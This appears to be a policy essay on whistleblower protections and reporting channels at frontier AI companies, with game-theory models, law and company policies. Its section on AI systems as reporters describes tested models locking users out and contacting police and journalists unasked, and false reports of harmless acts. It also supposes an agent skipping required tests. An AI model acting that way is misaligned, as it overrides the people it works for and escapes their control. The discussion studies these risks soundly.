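Suppose each of *n* witnesses gains *b* if at least one of them reports, and anyone who reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A witness who reports gets *b* − *c* for certain. A witness who stays silent gets *b* if any of the others reports and nothing otherwise. If each of the others independently stays silent with probability *q*, they all stay silent with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so a silent witness gets *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average.

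Now look for an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. If reporting were worth more than silence, everyone would report, and each would then do better by leaving it to the rest. If silence were worth more, nobody would report, and any one of them would gain by speaking up. So the two must be worth the same:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all *n* stay silent is q^n, or

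P(nobody reports) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The exponent is 2 for two witnesses and falls towards 1 as the group grows. Because c/b is less than 1, a smaller exponent raises the chance that nobody reports, which approaches c/b. If the cost c is half the benefit b, that chance is 25% with two witnesses and 46% with ten.

| Witnesses | Independent model: chance of a report (p = 2%) | Volunteer's dilemma: chance that a given person reports (c/b = 0.5) | Volunteer's dilemma: chance of a report |
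|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 7% | 54% |
| 50 | 64% | 1% | 51% |

The probabilities in the table depend on invented values of *p* and c/b, so only the trends are worth comparing. Adding witnesses greatly raises the chance that someone reports in the independent model, but slightly lowers it in the volunteer's dilemma.

Laboratory results partly support Diekmann's model. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had groups of different sizes play the game for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which contradicts it. They favour the explanation that people choose somewhat erratically, so in a big group somebody is likely to volunteer even when it doesn't pay.

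Some of Diekmann's assumptions fit an AI company well. Everyone who wanted the breach stopped benefits from a safer model, no matter who reported it, while the reporter bears most of the burden. Witnesses on the same team also often know who else knows about the breach.

Other assumptions fit badly:

- **Equal costs.** A wealthy engineer with citizenship and offers from three rivals risks much less than a new hire on a visa. The larger the group, the likelier it is to include someone for whom reporting is cheap.
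- **No satisfaction from acting.** In Diekmann's model a witness cares only whether somebody reports. Someone who feels a personal duty gains *M* by reporting even if a colleague would have done it anyway, and reports regardless of the others if *M* exceeds the cost. The moral motives in Beri and Baker's cases suggest that such people make up a large share of those who come forward.
- **Knowledge of the other witnesses.** Frontier developers have become more secretive, and an employee may not know what the person at the next desk is working on. Someone who believes they are the only witness can't leave the job to anybody else. Secrecy also reduces the number of witnesses, of course.
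- **One report is enough.** Authorities may ignore a single complaint and take five seriously. Wilson and colleagues describe Boeing employees who each saw safety hazards but did not know about one another, so none could give the full account. Witnesses in that position hold back because they fear being the only one, and an additional report makes the next one safer.

The independent model is therefore closer for people who act out of duty, and Diekmann's for people who mainly want the problem fixed.

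Diekmann's model also shows why trust in the authority matters. If only a fraction *a* of reports leads to action, the expected benefit falls to a × b, and c/b in the formula becomes c/(a × b). With ten witnesses and a cost equal to a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody reports is 17% if every report leads to action, 36% if half do, and 100% if only a fifth do.

The game has other equilibria, in which one particular person reports and the others correctly expect them to. Strangers have no way of agreeing who that person should be, but a company or a law can name someone. Making a specific member of the safety team responsible for reporting a missed test would remove everyone's excuse for waiting. But the rest of the team would then rely on one person, whom the company might pressure.

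### Proving retaliation

An employee who loses a job after making a report has to show that the two events are connected, and the employer will usually have another explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part in the decision. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that colleagues form their own views about why it happened. Staff may have done so again in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company and the researchers disagree about the reasons.

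The rules on who must prove what therefore matter. Ganz and Koch recommend that the employee first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer would then have to show, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. SB 53 shifts the burden to the employer in the same way once the employee has made an initial case.

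A separate California law, SB 497, makes the first step easier still. If an employer fires, demotes or disciplines someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. An employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91, but the employee could still sue under the ordinary rules. The presumption is also little help against the "subtle, indirect consequences" short of dismissal that one survey respondent expected. If managers stop inviting an engineer to planning meetings, for example, the engineer may never be able to show why.

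Safety researchers face a further problem because finding faults is their job. An employer can argue that a researcher who raised one was doing routine work, not blowing the whistle. Ganz and Koch note that states differ on whether the law protects such "duty speech". A clear rule would most help safety researchers, who are the most likely to notice a breach.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill, adopts the "contributing factor" test. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which has a better chance of passing. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the whistleblower bill's "appropriately respond" wording because an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, which no comparable statute requires.

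### Jobs, back pay and penalties

An employee who wins under the federal bill would get their job back, with double back pay, interest and compensation for other losses. The share of the employee's loss this covers depends on whether courts count stock as pay, which is unsettled.

If back pay excludes equity, it would be based on salary alone, which for the median Anthropic engineer is roughly $240,000 to $312,000 a year. Doubled, that is $479,000 to $624,000, about as much as a full year's pay including stock, so the bill would compensate this engineer fairly well for a year out of work. But if the dismissal also wiped out $2 million in stock that was due to vest later, double back pay would cover only 19% to 24% of the total loss. The engineer would have to rely on getting reinstated or on persuading a court to award the rest as damages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity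 explicitly, which would matter most to senior staff with large holdings, who also tend to know the most.

Remedies also take time. When John Barnett complained that Boeing had retaliated against him, the federal investigation took nearly four years, and lawyers did not take his testimony until three years after that. An employee with a mortgage may not be able to wait that long, and by then the model that caused the dispute would be long obsolete. Wilson and colleagues propose letting employees go to federal court if the government hasn't decided their case within 180 days. A court order that keeps the employee in the job while the case continues would help sooner. SB 53 allows such orders, and Gitau and colleagues want to add them to the federal bill.

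Speed matters even more to employees on visas, because a payment years later doesn't help someone who has already had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues suggest that anyone who can credibly show that retaliation put their visa at risk should get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case is open. The employee would not have to win the case first.

This compensation does little to punish the company. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much roughly every ten minutes. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such a fine will not deter anyone, though the threat of a lawsuit might. The federal bill contains no fine. Gitau and colleagues would add one of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or $5 million for the same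 company, along with possible prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate. They expect few prosecutions, but a manager willing to spend the company's money on a settlement might still hesitate to risk a criminal record.

Even where protection is good, employees who don't know the rules may need luck to qualify for it. Koch describes a former Google employee who raised concerns about research misconduct, lost the job and eventually reached a settlement. Some of the employee's emails helped the case because they contained a word, "fraud" as Koch remembers it, that indicated a suspected crime and so brought the complaint within whistleblower law. A colleague with the same concerns who had written "misleading" instead might have had a weaker case.

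### Agreements that discourage reporting

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested stock. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $2 million at risk. The company dropped the policy after press coverage.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements are more common and harder to object to, since companies have real secrets to protect. Courts will often refuse to enforce one against an employee who reports a crime to the authorities, but the employee has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled. One respondent to the Initiative's survey believed that using a government channel would have broken the confidentiality agreements they had signed. That belief would have prevented a report even if it was wrong.

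The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who had made a protected report. According to Gitau and colleagues, this would help people who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute, but would do little for the larger number who stay silent because they believe the contract binds them. They propose copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation. Under this rule, the SEC can penalise a company for the wording of its contracts without finding an employee who stayed silent because of it. OpenAI employees invoked the rule in a complaint to the SEC in July 2024.

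Unlike most remedies, a rule of this kind does not depend on someone coming forward first, because an authority can enforce it by reading a company's standard contracts. Checking would take little work, since the same template covers thousands of staff. Companies could still protect trade secrets, as long as their contracts made clear that staff may take safety concerns to the authorities. If lawmakers extended the rule to outside evaluators, it might also help them, since their agreements with developers can now bar them from telling a regulator what they found.

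### Paying for reports

The SEC's whistleblower programme pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Beri and Baker report that it brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The False Claims Act, an older federal law, lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case.

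AI insiders can already use the SEC's whistleblower programme and the False Claims Act in some circumstances. The first could cover lying to investors about safety testing, and the second could cover lying about it to win a federal contract. Neither covers a company that skips its tests without misleading investors or a government customer.

The best evidence that financial rewards lead insiders to report comes from the False Claims Act. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied federal appeals court rulings that made whistleblower lawsuits under the Act more financially rewarding. After the rulings, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer, joined a larger share and settled a larger share. If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists with weak cases, those shares should have fallen.

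Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, with higher percentages to reflect the careers at stake. Penalties under current AI laws are too small for this to work. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, about six and a half months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. The reward is also uncertain. If one report in five led to a penalty, the researcher with an expected loss of $279,000 would need a penalty of about $4.6 million to break even on money alone. Raising the percentage wouldn't be enough, since even the whole $1 million would be worth only $200,000 on average. Moral motives reduce the sum needed, but a legislature that wants rewards to matter has to increase the penalties first.

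A reward tied to a penalty also pays nothing when the conduct is dangerous but legal. In California, covered employees can report catastrophic risks without alleging a violation, but such a reward would pay them nothing if no law was broken.

Critics of rewards worry most about false or worthless tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips weaken deterrence only if they succeed, because a company that expects to be fined whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. This is right, but worthless tips also take up staff time. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. Critics of the programme estimate that 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, which would mean 500 to 830 tips each that year. An AI office would receive far fewer, since few people have inside knowledge. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide could see the most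 serious problems. But the office would need scarcer expertise to judge each tip.

Another objection is that payment drives out moral motives, either because people no longer feel that reporting is a duty or because they don't want to look greedy. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence on this. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who all stood to gain from a False Claims Act case but gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. That study covered only 26 people, who had an obvious interest in describing themselves this way. The increase in lawsuits that Dey and colleagues found is more persuasive, because it shows that the financial incentive outweighed any loss of moral motivation.

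Companies fear that rewards will encourage staff to go straight to the government. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* notes that, according to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter internally. Most evidently didn't see a reward as a reason to bypass their employer, although the figure excludes people whose tips earned no award.

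The objection to rewards that applies most strongly to AI is that they can encourage insiders to delay reporting. If the reward grows with the penalty and the penalty grows with the damage, an insider gains by waiting. A court can later recover money that investors lose to fraud in the meantime, but the damage from a dangerous model might be irreversible. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, and an AI scheme could go further by paying a fixed sum for a report made before any harm. Fixed payments would also make it possible to reward reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, though they would require public money and someone to decide which warnings deserve it.

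The reward for reporting a breach must be smaller than the penalty the company pays, or a company and an employee could stage a breach and split the profit. Beri and Baker also advise against introducing a very generous reward scheme all at once, because companies might cite it as a reason to resist audits.

### Fewer people in the room

All these measures depend on a person seeing the breach. Frontier developers increasingly use AI systems for work that teams of engineers used to do. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

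Suppose that projects led by people have five witnesses, projects led by an AI system have one supervisor, and each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting a breach. If people lead every project, the average chance that a breach is reported is 9.6%. This falls to 7.6% if AI leads 26% of projects, and to 3.5% if it leads 80%. The probabilities are invented, but the chance of a report would also fall with any other fixed chance per person.

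In Diekmann's model, losing colleagues might even make a report more likely, because a sole supervisor can't wait for somebody else to act. But other factors make a report less likely. The supervisor may see only a summary of the work, which might not mention that an AI system skipped half the tests. When only one person knew about a breach, the company can easily work out who reported it. The supervisor also approved the work and may share the blame.

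Engineers can also slow down dangerous work by refusing to do it, whether or not they report it. If a company can give the same work to an AI system, it no longer faces that check, and it no longer involves an engineer who could report what happened.

### AI systems as reporters

An AI system that does the work has access to the evidence, so it could in principle report a breach itself. Some models have done this in tests without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), its report on testing the model, describes simulated cases of serious wrongdoing in which testers gave the model access to email and other tools and told it to act boldly. The model sometimes locked users out of their systems and wrote to journalists and the police.

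*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on staged misconduct. How often they reported it varied widely between model families. Reporting rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complicated or the model had other obvious ways to proceed. A developer could therefore change the reporting rate a great deal by rewording the instructions, without telling the model to keep quiet.

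AI systems can also misjudge what is worth reporting. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing model behaviour, in October 2025, it described models that tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A company may run millions of conversations a day, so even a tiny rate of false alarms would overwhelm whoever received them. Someone could also try to harm a rival by planting forged documents where the rival's AI system would find them.

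Copies of a model are not independent witnesses, because they share the same training and tend to miss or misjudge the same things. In the formula for independent reports, a thousand copies therefore count as little more than one. The developer under suspicion also controls that training. It could teach a model never to contact outsiders, and it would have a legitimate reason, since customers do not want software that sends their files to the police on mere suspicion. Safety researchers also object to models that act against the people in charge of them whenever the models judge it right, because a model with bad judgement or bad aims would do the same.

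A more modest arrangement avoids some of these problems. A developer could have its AI systems flag every departure from a required test procedure to a named person, with the records attached, and leave that person to decide whether to report it. This would make breaches easier to notice, but that person would still be an employee who could lose their salary, unvested stock and perhaps a visa by reporting.

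## Reporting channels inside and outside the company

The safety researcher in the earlier example could report the skipped biological-weapons tests to a manager, an anonymous hotline, the state attorney general, a federal agency, the European Commission or a newspaper. These recipients have different duties, and some protect the researcher's name much better than others.

### The anonymous process that SB 53 requires

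SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

A researcher who reports anonymously can receive updates if the company uses a reporting platform that issues a case number and a password. The researcher logs in to read messages and answer questions without giving a name.

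If the researcher files on 2 April, the first update is due in early May, but the directors may not see the report until the end of June. By then, staff could have been using the untested model for almost three months. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require the directors to act on the report. A company could comply for a long time by writing every month that it was still investigating.

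If the company sends no update, it breaks a state statute, and an employee can report that to the attorney general as a separate violation. Proving that an update never came is far easier than proving that a model is dangerous, so the update requirement may be the most useful part of the process for someone with little evidence.

The anonymous reporting process does not fully protect the reporter's identity. The company must withhold a report from an officer or director only if the reporter has accused that person of wrongdoing. Suppose a vice president who is a company officer told the team to stop testing. If the researcher writes only that "the team skipped tests", the vice president will receive the report with the other officers and directors. Naming the vice president prevents this, but it also reveals that the report's author knew who gave the order.

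A report may have very few possible authors. In the earlier example, five people knew about the tests, and two of them were covered employees. If the company lets only covered employees use the channel, it has two suspects instead of five. The Institute for Law & AI raises this problem and also criticises the law for requiring a "reasonable" process without defining one. The company could assign the channel to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might later be the subject of a report. Ganz and Koch propose that the board govern the channel and accept reports directly from employees.

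### What the companies have published

Employees can judge a reporting channel before using it only if they can read its rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish these rules. By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not. Most of what outsiders know about the channels at Google DeepMind and xAI comes from the companies' answers to a questionnaire, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

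OpenAI has the most complete public reporting policy. The January version (OpenAI, 2026) lets employees and contractors report failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. They can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter.

OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. For "misconduct", it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For an "AI safety concern", Compliance and subject experts consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".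 The review has no deadline, and the policy commits OpenAI only to telling the reporter once it is over.

The skipped tests fit both categories. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its framework as a safety concern, and violations of AI law and intentional violations of its own AI safety policies as misconduct. A researcher who writes "I'm worried that we tested this model too little" may get a review of who made the decision, but has a much weaker claim to an investigation than one who writes "we broke SB 53 by leaving out six required tests."

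AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one. AIWI also welcomed an anonymous channel that isn't limited to covered employees. But it found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and no right of appeal. OpenAI may do these things anyway, and SB 53 requires the first two, but an employee who has read only the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

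Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and seems to let outside research partners and evaluators report too. Anonymous reports went through a platform from an outside firm, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. Reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. The weakness of this arrangement is that the officer is in charge of the framework, so a report that the company broke it may reflect badly on the officer even if it doesn't accuse that person of anything.

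In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised version that adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about a possible violation. For example, an engineer who isn't sure whether six tests out of 12 are enough to satisfy the framework can ask without accusing anyone.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. It said that staff can report breaches of the safety framework and that the anonymous channel has technical measures to protect identities.

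xAI's unpublished policy covers only violations of law. If xAI counts as a large frontier developer, SB 53 has widened the policy without xAI changing a word, because breaking its own framework is now illegal. A danger that breaks no law still falls outside. xAI told the Institute that it accepts anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the sender. In its framework of June 2026, xAI includes "employee escalation" in a list of ways it may learn of incidents.

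There is less information about Meta. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from December 2025, reports that Meta did not respond to questions about its approach. It also reports that the company enforced an arbitration clause that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book criticizing the company. Meta's engineers will have noticed that dispute, although it concerned a book rather than a report to a regulator.

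| Company | Published policy | Can staff report a framework breach? | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, with technical protection |
| Anthropic | For framework breaches | Yes | Yes, through an outside platform |
| Google DeepMind | General code of conduct only | Yes, by its own account | Yes, with technical protection, by its own account |
| xAI | No | Only if the breach is illegal | Yes, with no technical measures specified |
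| Meta | No, as of January 2026 | Not public | Not public |

The questionnaire answers may not be reliable. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claimed that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, but outsiders can't check this. OpenAI also chose the answer that its policy broadly protects disclosures to outside parties, and the question gave journalists as an example. But its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, and its 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

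Even a good policy may not give an employee any rights. AIWI warns that a company's promises are generally unenforceable unless they expressly create legal rights and the employment contract doesn't cancel them. Most American technology workers have "at-will" contracts, which let the employer dismiss them without giving a reason. The contractor in the earlier example could report the skipped tests under OpenAI's policy, but would have trouble suing in California if OpenAI then ended the contract.

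Nobody outside these companies knows how much staff use the channels. As of December 2025, none of the six developers that AIWI tracks (these five and Mistral) regularly published figures on reports and outcomes, though AIWI notes that Anthropic had shared some information informally. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean few breaches or little trust. The share of reports made anonymously would be more informative, because people who trust a channel have less reason to withhold their names.

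### The attorney general, federal agencies and Congress

An employee in California can report to the state attorney general without first reporting to the company. The attorney general runs a telephone hotline for reporting violations of state or federal law, and covered employees can also use it to report catastrophic risks.

*Labor Code section 1102.7*, as published by Public.Law, requires the attorney general to refer each hotline call to the appropriate authority, which must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI slightly overstates the case in writing that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements, but the guarantee lasts only through that review. Afterward, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other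 state agencies. According to the text from Counsel Stack, they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include the risk to the employee.

A report can also stall because the person who answers the phone doesn't understand it. Ganz and Koch noted that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert, which should help if the calls reach that person.

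From January 2027, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires California's attorney general to produce an annual anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summaries will give some figures on how much the channel is used, but they need not cover reports from other employees, such as the product engineer in the example, so the totals may understate how many people came forward.

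SB 53 doesn't define the "federal authority" to which covered employees may report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI, so a protected report might reach an official with no mandate to deal with it. The Securities and Exchange Commission is a natural choice if the company misled investors. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the federal Dodd-Frank Act does not protect someone from retaliation if they reported only to their employer. An employee who wants that protection has to contact the Commission as well, before the retaliation occurs.

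Employees who report to Congress are less certain to be protected. OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to Congress, but the Institute doubts that "federal authority" includes individual members. Section 1102.5 does protect employees who give information about a violation to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, so testifying to a Senate inquiry is probably safer than emailing a senator.

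Any of these recipients will want evidence, and collecting it is risky. OpenAI treats taking documents out of its systems as theft unless the law protects doing so. The researcher should see a lawyer before copying the test records.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. Ganz and Koch describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI. The tool opened about nine months before the Whistleblower Directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, so early users had to rely on confidentiality or other laws.

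The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. California's hotline rules contain no comparable requirement. However, the directive binds member states, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the directive's deadlines may not apply to reports made to the AI Office.

An insider in San Francisco may still prefer the European tool, because the AI Act applies to companies that sell their models in the EU, wherever the engineers work, and the AI Office has specialist staff. Ganz and Koch expected American insiders to consider using it if no expert office opened in the United States. But California's laws don't clearly protect an employee who reports to a foreign authority, and the directive may not protect them either.

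The EU also has some influence over the companies' own channels. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI includes whistleblower protections. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Advice services and the press

An insider may want advice before telling anyone in authority. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which puts anonymous questions to independent technical experts the insider helps choose. It also refers people to lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants towards legal defence.

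California's whistleblower laws don't protect someone who gives confidential information to a charity, so Third Opinion asks people to leave it out of their questions. The researcher could ask whether half of a standard set of biological tests can ever support a conclusion that a model is safe, and an expert could give a useful answer. It would be much harder to ask about odd results from an unreleased model without revealing the important details. A lawyer can hear the whole story in confidence but may not be able to judge the science.

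Transformer reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for published policies. AIWI's founder would not name the company.

California doesn't expressly protect disclosure to the press, even when danger is imminent. In the EU, public disclosure can qualify for protection in three situations, which OpenAI sets out for its European staff:

- the employee has already reported through an official channel and nobody took appropriate action in time;
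- the employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest;
- the employee reasonably fears that the authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone might hide or destroy the evidence.

Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice includes protection of this kind, but they do not recommend it for American AI laws because it has no precedent in the United States. That seems to be a judgement about what could pass, not about whether the European rule would work. The Transformer article, written by someone who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them had first tried an official channel and failed. This counts against the common fear that staff would take trade secrets straight to reporters.

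The table shows where California law protects an employee.

| Recipient | Any employee reporting a violation of law | Covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No |
| Federal agency | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear, but testimony to an inquiry qualifies | Unclear |
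| EU AI Office | Unclear | No express protection |
| Advice charity | No express protection | No express protection |
| Press | No express protection | No express protection |

### Holding reports in escrow

All these channels require one person to report first. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a way around this in *Information Escrows*. A witness deposits a report with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed until someone else reports the same problem, then forwards both. If no second report arrives, the accused never learns of the first.

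The main benefit is that nobody has to stand alone. Suppose each of five witnesses has a 5% chance of reporting openly but, because escrow feels safer, a 30% chance of making a deposit. If they act independently, the chance of at least one open report is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The chance that at least two make deposits, which releases the reports, is

1 − 0.7^5 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7^4 ≈ 47%

These probabilities are invented, but they show how much escrow's effectiveness depends on the number of witnesses. With two witnesses, escrow does slightly worse than open reporting (9% against 10%), and with one it never releases anything. Escrow would therefore suit a breach that a whole team saw, but would be useless where a single engineer supervises AI systems that do the work.

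AI safety raises two further difficulties. In a sexual harassment case, one of the uses Ayres and Unkovic had in mind, the intermediary can match complaints by the name of the accused. But two engineers might describe the same skipped test so differently that nobody connects their reports. A form that asks for the model, the test and the date would help. Delay is the more serious problem, because a warning about a dangerous model could sit in a sealed file while the company releases the model. The depositor could set a date after which the intermediary forwards the report regardless, or asks again for permission.

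The choice of intermediary also affects legal protection. A private escrow service is not on California's list of recipients for protected reports. If the attorney general ran the escrow, a deposit would look much more like an ordinary protected report.

### Surveys that hide who complained

A garbled survey gives each respondent a way to deny having complained. Everyone answers a yes-or-no question, and before anybody sees the answers, a computer randomly changes some of the "no" answers to "yes", but never a "yes" to "no". The idea draws on work by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who studied how an authority can learn from informants whom the wrongdoer can punish.

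Suppose a company asks 100 staff whether they have seen their team skip a required safety test. Ten have, and answer "yes". The other 90 answer "no", but the computer changes 20% of those answers, or about 18, to "yes". The company therefore sees about 28 yeses.

Because the company knows the flipping rate, it can work backwards. If *t* people truly answered "yes", the expected number of recorded yeses is

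t + 0.2 × (100 − t) = 20 + 0.8t

Setting this equal to 28 gives *t* = 10. But a manager who sees one engineer's "yes" learns little, because only 10 of the 28 recorded yeses, or 36%, are true. Punishing all 28 would mean punishing 18 people who had no complaint.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the number of flipped answers varies by chance. With 100 people and ten true yeses, the estimate would usually fall between about 1 and 19. With 1,000 people and 100 true yeses, it would usually fall between about 71 and 129, which is accurate enough to show whether skipped tests are common. The method is nearly useless for a team of five, because one true yes raises the expected number of recorded yeses only from 1 to 1.8, a difference that chance could easily produce.

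Boudreau and colleagues (2023) tested garbling in telephone surveys about harassment by managers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Workers reported more threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment under garbling than when interviewers asked them directly. Leaving the worker's team out of the record did not clearly raise reporting, which suggests that people want stronger protection than that. The trial is good evidence that fear suppresses answers to direct questions, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies, because a worker whom a manager has hit knows that something wrong has happened, while an engineer may be unsure whether a shortened test breaks the framework.

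A garbled survey also can't replace a report. A board could learn from it that about a tenth of staff have seen skipped tests, but not which tests or which model. Directors could best use it to check whether a hotline gets few reports because little is wrong.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's reasoning also applies to investigations. If an authority visits a company only after a complaint, the managers can infer from any visit that somebody complained. An authority that sometimes investigates without a complaint protects its informants in the same way that the flipped answers protect survey respondents.

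### Whether to report inside first

The main evidence for internal reporting comes from Stubben and Welch (2020), who studied the records of NAVEX, the firm whose platform Anthropic uses. Companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. A high number of reports may therefore be a good sign that problems reach managers early enough to be fixed.

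The study can't show that the reports caused the improvement. Well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the breaches that matter most here. If a company skips a test for biological-weapons risks and nobody has been hurt, a lawsuit is unlikely whether the company corrects the problem or hides it.

The case against reporting internally first rests largely on the risk of retaliation. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. Whether that means internal reporters face a higher risk depends on what share of all whistleblowers report internally, which nobody knows. If the share were 95%, internal reporters would face the same risk as other whistleblowers. If it were 75%, as among the Commission's award recipients,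 they would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. Internal reporting plausibly does raise the risk, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential tip it never hears about.

Where to report the skipped tests depends largely on whether senior leaders already know about them. If one manager signed the form to meet a deadline, an internal report could get the remaining tests done within days, faster than any authority is likely to act. If senior leaders approved the shortcut, an internal report gives them time to rewrite the framework or work out who complained. AIWI puts the question of whether leaders know near the top of its advice to insiders, and recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious.

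Where the answer is unclear, the researcher could report internally first, then go to the attorney general if the first monthly update contains nothing of substance. That limits the delay to about a month. If staff are already using a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, a month is too long, and it would be better to report internally and to the attorney general on the same day.

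## Auditors and their duty to report what they find

An auditor could discover the skipped biological-weapons tests even if everyone at the company kept quiet. Auditors don't depend on the developer for a visa or unvested stock, and their job is to look for breaches. But the developer usually hires them, pays them and decides who reads their findings. An audit can therefore make someone much more likely to see and recognise a breach without making an authority any more likely to hear about it.

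### How a compliance audit would run

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an outside firm could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They call this a "review" rather than an "audit" because they had voluntary checks in mind. SB 53 has since made following the framework a legal duty for large developers, so "audit" now fits. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

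In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework says, not whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised six tests and ran six would pass, even if most experts thought it needed twelve.

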